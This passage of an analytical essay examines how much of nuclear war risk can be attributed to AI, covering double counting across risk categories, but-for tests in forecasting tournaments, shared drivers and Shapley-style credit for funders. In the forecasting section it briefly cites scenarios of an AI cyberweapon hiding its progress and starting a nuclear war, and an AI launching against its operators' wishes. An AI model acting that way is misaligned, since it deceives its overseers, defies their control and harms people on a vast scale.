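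The factor of ten is harder to defend as a general rule. Multiplying Ord's figure for nuclear war by ten gives an indirect risk of 1%, which is at least conceivable, but doing the same with his figure for AI gives 100%. Presumably nobody at 80,000 Hours meant the factor to apply to AI, but then it has to depend on the problem, and a single multiplier doesn't explain why it should be ten for one problem and less than one for another. The commenter's complaint is fair to that extent. Leaving out the indirect risk would be just as arbitrary, though, because it is the same as using a factor of zero, which is probably less accurate for nuclear war.

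### How forecasting questions assign a cause

Forecasters need a rule for deciding what caused a catastrophe. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included a question on nuclear weapons causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The weapons had to be the direct or proximate cause of the deaths, and famine in a nuclear winter would qualify. Under the organisers' "but-for" test, nuclear weapons were a proximate cause if the event would have been extremely unlikely without their substantial involvement in the year before it. The organisers suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed. If that would not have made the event dramatically less likely, the weapons weren't a proximate cause.

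Under this rule, a sufficiently deadly nuclear war goes in the nuclear row no matter who or what launched the weapons, even if AI triggered it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, avoided the term "nuclear war" so that its questions would include the use of nuclear weapons by terrorists. It did not ask about accidental detonations, which it distinguishes from deliberate launches in response to a false alarm.

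Many of the same wars could also be counted in the AI row. Teams of forecasters in the tournament wrote down their reasons, and Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, quotes some of these. One team described a military cyberweapon that learns to hide its progress and starts a nuclear war to prove itself. Another thought "the possibility of AI leading to nuclear war is increasing over time". Both teams gave these as reasons for their forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so at least some forecasters were counting AI-triggered nuclear wars as AI catastrophes.

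Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* on Metaculus used narrower wording, asking whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode". The community forecast was 35% on one date and 27% on another. "Failure-mode" suggests that an AI system has to go wrong, but AI could also help start a nuclear war even if every system works as intended.

The table applies both wordings to four wars, each of which kills more than a tenth of humanity and would not have happened without AI. The third column shows the result if AI had to pass the same but-for test as nuclear weapons.

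| How the war starts | Nuclear weapons, but-for test | AI, but-for test | "AI failure-mode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system launches against its operators' wishes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaders launch because AI software reports an attack that isn't happening | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AI finds a rival's submarines, as designed, and the rival fires first | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| An AI race sours relations, and ten years later a war starts over something else, with no AI involved | Yes | No, because of the one-year limit | No |

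All four wars count towards AI's counterfactual share and are also in the nuclear row. Adding the two rows counts three of them twice under the but-for test for AI, and one or two of them twice under the "failure-mode" wording. The one-year limit makes sense if someone has to judge a question after the event, since nobody could trace every influence back for decades, but it removes the arms race from AI's row entirely.

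The but-for test can also leave a catastrophe out of both the AI row and the nuclear row, though only in a contrived case. Suppose an AI system starts a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, just as generals were about to start one anyway, and it has a pathogen ready in case the missiles fail. The generals would have launched without the AI, and if there had been no nuclear weapons, the AI would have killed as many people with the pathogen. Neither AI nor nuclear weapons pass the test, so the deaths are counted in neither row.

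Superforecasters in the tournament gave median forecasts of 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe. If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of at least one catastrophe ranges from 4% (if every AI catastrophe is also a nuclear one) to 6.13% (if none is). For extinction, the medians are 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI, so the range is narrower, from 0.38% to 0.45%.

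The organisers asked for the total separately instead of adding up the rows, which is a good way to avoid double counting. The superforecasters' median for any catastrophe by 2100 was 9.05%, while the rows for nuclear weapons, AI, biological risks and natural causes add up to about 8%. For extinction, the total was 1% and the rows add up to 0.47%. Double counting alone would make the rows add up to more than the total. They add up to less, probably because forecasters left room for dangers that had no row. Medians of separate questions also needn't add up to the median total, and the biological figures come from a later survey. The comparison therefore can't show whether the same nuclear wars were counted in two rows.

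Some published AI estimates are safer to add to a nuclear total than others. Hadshar cites an estimate from the Future Fund, a grantmaker, of a 5.8% chance by 2070 that humanity goes extinct or loses much of its potential through "loss of control of AGI". That wording leaves out wars that people start because of AI, so it overlaps little with a nuclear estimate. The wording matters less when the death threshold is very high. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the broad word "cause", and 76 forecasters gave it a 2% chance. Since hardly any nuclear war would leave so few people alive, it makes little difference whether that figure includes nuclear wars triggered by AI.

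### Adding probabilities that begin with "given"

One reader of Ord wrote down a formula for how great-power war leads to extinction through other hazards:

$$P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{war}) = P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{war, pandemic}) + P(\text{extinction} \mid \text{war, AI}) + \dots$$

The idea behind the formula is sound, but the formula leaves out the probability of each hazard. Suppose, using deliberately exaggerated figures, that a great-power war has a 10% chance of leading to an engineered pandemic and a 20% chance of leading to a loss of control over AI. Each figure includes the 2% chance that both happen. Extinction follows in 56% of the futures with a pandemic, in 62% of those with a loss of control, and in 80% of those with both. The formula then gives 56% + 62% = 118%.

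Each term needs to be multiplied by the chance of its hazard, which gives 0.10 × 56% + 0.20 × 62% = 18%. That still counts extinctions twice in the futures with both hazards, so 0.02 × 80% = 1.6% has to come off, leaving 16.4%. For two hazards $H_1$ and $H_2$, war $W$ and extinction $X$, the corrected formula is

$$P(X \mid W) = P(H_1 \mid W)\,P(X \mid W, H_1) + P(H_2 \mid W)\,P(X \mid W, H_2) - P(H_1, H_2 \mid W)\,P(X \mid W, H_1, H_2),$$

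plus a term for extinction when neither hazard occurs, which is zero in the example. With more than two hazards the corrections multiply. It is easier to sort the futures into cases that exclude each other (only a pandemic, only AI, both, neither) and add each case once.

### One driver behind several pathways

Double counting can also happen inside a single estimate of AI's effect. It could affect the pathways that Kempkey and colleagues trace from small wars, because the spread of AI capabilities drives several of them. The researchers name four other conditions that recur across the pathways: information quality, shorter decision times, how threatened the great powers feel, and the erosion of norms. They note these shared drivers but don't correct for them.

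The size of the error depends on the probabilities. Suppose AI capabilities spread widely in half of all futures. In those futures, each of two pathways has a 40% chance of leading to a great-power war, and in the other half neither can. Each pathway then has a 20% chance overall, and adding the two gives 40%. The correct figure is 32%, because at least one such war occurs in 64% of the futures in which AI spreads, and those are half of the total. An analyst who allows for overlap but treats the pathways as independent gets 36%, which is still too high. Both pathways depend on AI spreading, so they lead to war in the same futures more often than independent pathways would.

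With a 4% chance for each pathway instead of 40%, the sum is 4% and the correct figure is 3.9%. So for the small probabilities common in this field, adding pathways overstates the total only slightly. The more serious problem is that the shared driver can make every estimate wrong in the same direction. If AI capabilities don't reach smaller states and armed groups, all of the estimates are too high, and having many pathways doesn't correct the error.

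A shared driver has the opposite effect along one pathway. Take the three chances in the researchers' Model A: that great powers join a small war, that it escalates, and that diplomacy fails. Suppose again that AI spreads in half of all futures and raises each of these chances by half where it does. Because the three increases occur together, half of the futures have no added risk and the other half have $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ times the risk, so great-power war is about 2.2 times as likely on average. Each chance rises by 25% on average, and multiplying those averages gives only 1.95 times, which understates the risk by about a tenth.

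A forecaster can avoid both errors by estimating everything twice, once for futures with the driver and once for futures without it, and averaging only at the end. This requires a forecast of how likely AI capabilities are to spread. Guest took a simpler precaution by presenting his four pathways as percentages of a single increase in nuclear risk. The pathways can't add up to more than 100% of that increase, although Guest could still have counted some wars twice when he estimated it.

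### Wars that nobody counts

Specialists in nuclear risk may leave AI out of their estimates, and specialists in AI risk may leave out nuclear war. In the illustration, the first group would report 8% and the second 10%. These add up to 18%, which omits the 12 points that the 42% counts twice.

Some estimates seem to leave out nuclear wars that AI makes more likely. Guest assumed that nobody builds transformative AI, and loss-of-control estimates such as the Future Fund's exclude wars that people start. An online post, written to persuade a large funder to widen its work on AI, puts the chance of a catastrophe related to advanced AI at 26%. By its figures, nearly 17 of those points come from dangers that involve no loss of control, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse, so counting only loss of control would miss about two thirds of the risk.

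The nuclear side is harder to check. The tournament's nuclear question was about the future forecasters actually expected, so in principle the superforecasters' 4% already includes wars due to AI. But the Forecasting Research Institute reports that many forecasters began with a base rate, or how often something has happened in the past. The most common base rate was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than a tenth of humanity. Others adjusted for near misses in the Cold War. That record comes almost entirely from years without advanced AI, so forecasters who relied on it may have left AI out unintentionally. The 4% might therefore be closer to the risk in a reference world than in the projected one.

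Correcting a published total by subtracting an overlap is risky because the nuclear figure may never have included AI. If it didn't, the subtraction removes wars that were counted only in the AI row. It is better to ask the forecasters whether their nuclear figure would fall if AI stopped advancing. A forecaster who says it wouldn't has either left AI out or thinks AI makes no difference on balance, and a second question can show which.

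### Whether AI needs a row of its own

One participant in the 80,000 Hours discussion thought that essentially all AI risk passes through some more concrete event, and another thought that many, perhaps most, of AI's routes to extinction do. If all of them do, a table that sorts risks by final mechanism doesn't need a row for AI, because every AI catastrophe is already counted in another row.

The claim is plausible for mass death, because AI is software and people die of physical causes such as explosions, infections and hunger. The tournament's teams named nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways AI might kill, and both have their own rows in most lists of risks. The teams also named attacks on supply chains, nanobots and technologies nobody has thought of yet, which usually have no row. One team imagined an AI system that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding.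 These causes could go in a row for "other" disasters, but if AI accounted for most of the risk in that row, "other" would not describe it well.

The claim fails more clearly for existential catastrophe, because the definition includes a permanent loss of humanity's potential even if no one dies. In Ord's slow slide, people hand over more and more power until AI runs the future. This involves no war, plague or famine, so no other row would cover it.

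Even where the claim holds, it affects only how the catastrophes are categorized. Suppose the 10 points of AI catastrophe without nuclear war in the illustration all came from engineered pandemics. An analyst could delete the AI column, move the 10 points to a pandemic column and still get a total of 30%. AI's contribution would also still be 22 points, because moving the points doesn't change the probability of catastrophe with or without AI. A reader who saw only the new columns, 20% for nuclear war and 10% for pandemics, could not tell that AI was behind most of both.

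## Using the share to set priorities

A funder who learns that AI accounts for 60% of nuclear war risk might decide to spend most of their nuclear budget on AI. That doesn't follow. The 60% is what would disappear if somebody removed AI's whole effect, which no grant can do. The funder needs to know how much risk the next grant would remove. (Existing arsenals account for 100% of the risk, and few people conclude that all the money should go to abolishing them, because nobody knows how to buy that.)

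Some invented costs show how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose that $100 million spent on AI agreements would undo a tenth of AI's effect, or 1.2 of its 12 points, and that $20 million spent on crisis communications would lower the chance that a great-power war turns nuclear from 55% to 53%. Since 30% of futures have such a war, the communications would remove 0.6 points. Per $10 million, the AI agreements would remove 0.12 points and the communications 0.3, or two and a half times as much.

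A funder who also cares about AI catastrophes without a nuclear war, which add 10 points of risk in the illustration, should also count the tenth of those that the AI agreements would prevent. The agreements then reduce risk by 0.22 points per $10 million, still less than the communications do. If the agreements cost half as much, they would reduce it by 0.44 points and be the better choice for this funder, but the reduction would be only 0.24 points for someone who cared about nuclear war alone. AI's share of nuclear risk is 60% in all of these cases.

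The share also doesn't account for how much others already spend, which usually affects the value of another grant. 80,000 Hours estimates quality-adjusted spending on nuclear security at around $1 billion a year, of which only about $30 million is philanthropic. It guesses that some good opportunities are therefore still unfunded, and warns that work on nuclear security could also do harm.

### Two measures that need not involve AI

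In the illustration, great-power war has a 30% chance with AI and turns nuclear 55% of the time. Diplomacy, such as settling a territorial dispute, might lower the chance of war to 20%. Safeguards, such as storing warheads away from their missiles, might lower the chance that a war turns nuclear to 40%. The 5% chance of nuclear war without a great-power war stays the same.

| Measure | Calculation | Risk of nuclear war | Reduction |
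|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.05 | 20% | none |
| Diplomacy | 0.20 × 0.55 + 0.80 × 0.05 | 15% | 5 points |
| Safeguards | 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05 | 15.5% | 4.5 points |
| Both | 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 | 12% | 8 points |

Doing both removes 8 points rather than 9.5 because diplomacy prevents a great-power war in 10 of the 100 futures, and safeguards have no effect in those futures. Without diplomacy, safeguards would have stopped 15% of those wars from turning nuclear, which accounts for the 1.5-point difference.

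Neither measure has to involve AI, even though AI made great-power war so likely and so dangerous. A cause can account for most of a risk even when the cheapest way to reduce that risk is to change something else. Real comparisons can be close. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert expected a crisis network to cut the risk by a quarter and AI risk assessment to cut it by a fifth, so the choice between them would depend mostly on cost and political feasibility.

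The table also shows that a measure's value depends on what else gets done. Safeguards remove 4.5 points on their own but only 3 if the diplomacy succeeds, and diplomacy removes 5 points alone but 3.5 after the safeguards. If the same money could remove 4 points elsewhere, a funder should pay for either measure but not both. Two funders who don't talk to each other could easily pay for one each, so that both get funded.

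### When two organisations claim the same reduction

Suppose a research group designs the safeguards and an advocacy group persuades governments to adopt them. The safeguards reduce the risk only if both groups do their work. Each group can therefore truthfully say that the risk would be 4.5 points higher if it had never existed. Their claims add up to 9 points, but the risk fell by only 4.5.

A forum post called *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives a similar example involving money. Victoria gives $1 million to effective charities after one organisation persuades her to pledge it and another tells her which charities to choose. If any one of the three had been missing, the charities would not have received the money, so each made a difference of $1 million, and so did all three together. According to the post, each of these claims is correct, but the three impacts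 can't be added to get the total, just as counterfactual shares of a risk can't. The post also warns against assuming that the others would have acted the same way if one had been missing. If a rival group would have persuaded Victoria instead, the first organisation's credit is much smaller.

Average credit is the average share applied to organisations, so it always adds up to the actual reduction:

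| Who did the work | Credit if each is removed alone | Average credit | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers and advocates, both needed for the safeguards | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 | 2.25 + 2.25 | 4.5 points |
| Diplomats and safeguard builders, whose work overlaps | 3.5 + 3 = 6.5 | 4.25 + 3.75 | 8 points |

The second row shows that counterfactual credit can also add up to too little. Without the diplomats' work, the safeguards would still have prevented some of the same wars.

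Counting the same impact more than once can waste money. Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, raised this concern about the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In one of his examples, four organisations each spend $500 to recruit the same donor, who gives $1,000. Each reports raising two dollars for every dollar spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

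A reply to Joey asked what a donor should do if research costs $6, promoting it costs another $6, and together they raise $10 but neither raises anything alone. If the research will happen anyway, the donor should pay for the promotion and turn $6 into $10. If the researchers only do the work because someone will promote it, a donor who pays for the promotion has helped spend $12 to raise $10. A donor large enough to fund both should compare the $10 with the full $12. A donor could not tell from either organisation's accounts which case applies.

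Other people who replied thought the problem was smaller in practice. Someone at 80,000 Hours said that the organisation rarely claims more than 30% of the impact of a career change, and usually assumes that the person would have made the same change up to four years later. Another participant had asked policy organisations how much credit they deserved and got answers like 40%, but didn't know what the number meant. Asking when the policy would have changed without them worked better. That question suits nuclear policy well, since the main benefit of an arms control agreement that comes five years early is five safer years.

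### Sempere, Parfit and the share of a joint effect

*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) makes the best-known case for average credit in philanthropy. In its first example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can pay jointly for project P, which needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, or separately for projects Q and R, which produce 10 each. If both pay for P, each can claim all 15 units, because P needs both of them. Two donors who each try to maximise their own counterfactual impact could therefore settle on P and produce 15 units instead of 20. Average credit gives each of them 7.5 units for P and 10 for a separate project, so they choose the separate projects.

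He also covers the opposite failure. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so by the counterfactual measure neither contributed anything. If ten people release copies of a dangerous AI model and the first copy does all the damage, that measure implies that none of them made things worse. Average credit assigns each a tenth of the damage. The same problem could arise with several countries' AI programmes if any one of them would have been enough to start an arms race.

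Sempere concedes the method has awkward results. If four parties are all necessary to save a life and one of them donates $5,000, the life costs $5,000 by the counterfactual measure and $20,000 by his. The higher price is right if the other three also spend $5,000 each time, because saving another life means paying for all four steps again. But the price depends on how the parties are grouped. In his vaccination example, a charity's cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20 when he counts the government as ten agencies instead of one. He asks himself whether he is "bean counting" and admits he has no good answer.

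The philosopher Derek Parfit had attacked a simpler version of the idea in 1984, in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. He called it the Share-of-the-Total View, which divides a joint benefit equally among the people who produced it. In his example, four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is 20 lives, which is more than ten, so on this view the fifth person should join. But the four could have saved the miners without help, so the ten other people would die needlessly.

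In Parfit's next case, the mission needs all four people to save the 100, but one of them could instead save 50 lives alone. If each rescuer is credited with a quarter of the 100, that person would save only 25 by staying, so they would seem to have reason to leave, and 50 more people would die. Parfit concludes that people should choose the act that results in the most lives saved, however many others contribute. A blog post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, applies this to charity, arguing that a donor whose gift was necessary to save a life saved a whole life, and so did everyone else whose help was necessary.

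Average credit is more sophisticated than dividing by the number of people, and it gets Parfit's second case right if the calculation includes what each person could do alone. The rescuer with the alternative adds 50 lives when joining an incomplete group and 100 when joining last. The average over the four possible positions is 62.5 lives, more than the 50 the rescuer could save alone. Sempere applies the same method to a foundation that has another use for its money.

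The first case is harder. One reply to Sempere gave an example with two funders, Alice and Bob. Bob has already paid $1,000 towards project P. Alice can complete P and add 15 units of value, or fund something else and add 10. Simply applying average credit gives her only 7.5 for P, so she funds the other project and the world loses 5 units. The reply suggested treating Bob's payment as fixed and sharing credit only among people whose decisions are still "live". Another commenter objected that a correct calculation would already do this.

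The disagreement is then mostly about how often other people's decisions can still change in response to one's own. One commenter thought they usually can for large funders, because other funders watch them and adjust. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" approach when people cooperate, which is a bit strong, since people still dispute it. The Pentagon's budget probably won't respond to a foundation's grant, so the foundation can take that budget as given. The few foundations that fund nuclear work probably do respond to each other. They could also plan together and ask what their combined money would achieve. They would then be a single agent, whose average credit and counterfactual credit are equal.

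Parfit also rejected looking only at single acts. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither shot changes whether he dies. Parfit thought both people acted wrongly because together they killed him. He proposed considering the acts as a set, much as we do with causes of war when we calculate their joint share.

A related mistake is to discount twice. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of tipping governments into adopting the safeguards, so its expected effect is 0.01 × 4.5 = 0.045 points. If fifty other groups also support the safeguards, the 1% already accounts for their work, and dividing the effect by 51 to share the credit would count them twice. In the comments on the post about Victoria, one participant made the same point about voting, saying that one can use either the chance of changing the outcome or a share of the credit,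 but not both.

### Broad labels

A broader label than AI can be given a larger share of the risk, and one forum commenter took this as far as subatomic particles. The commenter argued that a larger risk deserves more money only to the extent that work on it is correspondingly more cost-effective, which nobody can judge with labels this vague. The commenter would rather compare specific kinds of intervention, as charity evaluators such as GiveWell do.

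The size of the share doesn't seem to matter for the final decision. A grant for testing early-warning software removes the same amount of risk whether the funder files it under language models, AI or computers. Even if computers accounted for 90% of nuclear risk and AI for 60%, reclassifying the grant from AI to computers would not make it reduce more risk.

Funders can't evaluate every possible grant, so they have to decide where to look. If AI added only 0.2 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war, slowing AI could remove at most 0.2 points, and there would be little reason to hire people to find the best way of doing it. If AI added 12 points, the search could be worth years of work. A category of risk is also a better guide for the search when the risks in it share remedies. Standards for testing military AI might help with both false alarms and bad advice to commanders, whereas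 it is hard to think of anything that would reduce risk from subatomic particles in general.

Because the 12 points are a net figure, they are a ceiling only for policies that reduce all of AI's effects together. A policy that stopped only the harmful uses could remove more, so a small net share isn't quite enough reason to stop looking for one.

Narrower reference worlds are more useful for setting priorities. In the illustration, cooperation on AI would remove 6 points, which is at least a reason to look at agreements between governments. A number for "AI" as a whole gives almost no guidance on what to do. Clare had this problem with great-power war, and wrote in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* that he was not yet sure what people should do about it, though he had found a few approaches.

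### When some nuclear wars matter more than others

So far, every point of nuclear risk has counted equally. That is fair for a funder who cares about the people a war would kill, as long as the wars are of similar size, whether or not AI caused them.

The share may matter to someone who cares mainly about the distant future. In an online debate about extinction, one participant argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A war that wrecked Russia, the NATO countries and the supply chains for advanced chips might leave China to build powerful AI alone, which could lead to a permanent dictatorship. Their opponent replied that there has been little research on how much it matters who builds such AI first. The opponent also thought it would be a suspicious coincidence if the best ways to prevent nuclear deaths were also the best ways to improve what happens with AI,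 since working on AI directly should be more effective.

The two participants' views were closer than this suggests. The first also expected that any nuclear measure good enough to matter for future generations would look excellent judged by the lives it saved now, and had favoured spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI.

If the indirect effect is large, AI's share of what matters may be higher than its share of the risk, because wars due to AI may more often involve the United States and China in the middle of an AI race, when a war could do most to change who builds advanced AI. Suppose AI prevents no wars, and a war due to AI matters twice as much as any other. AI's 12 points then count as 24 against 8 for the rest, and its share rises from 60% to 75%. A large indirect effect also changes the ranking of measures. Storing food in neutral countries could save a great many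 people from famine after a nuclear war but would do little to affect who builds advanced AI, so it looks much better to the funder who counts deaths than to one focused on the indirect effect.

### A checklist for published claims

These questions apply to any claim that AI accounts for some share of nuclear war risk:

1. Which nuclear event does the claim cover, and over which years?
2. What replaces AI in the comparison: no AI at all, AI at today's level, or AI under some agreement?
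3. Does the author give the probability of war both with and without AI? A 60% share could be 12 points or 1.2.
4. Did the same people estimate both probabilities, and did they imagine AI stopping for reasons unrelated to the danger of war?
5. Does the estimate let AI change the chance of a great-power war, or only what happens once one has started?
6. Is it a counterfactual share or an average share, and does it subtract the wars AI would prevent?
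7. Has anyone added it to a total for nuclear war, or to the share of another cause?
8. If the author recommends spending money, what would the money pay for, how many points would it remove, and what would other people do without it?
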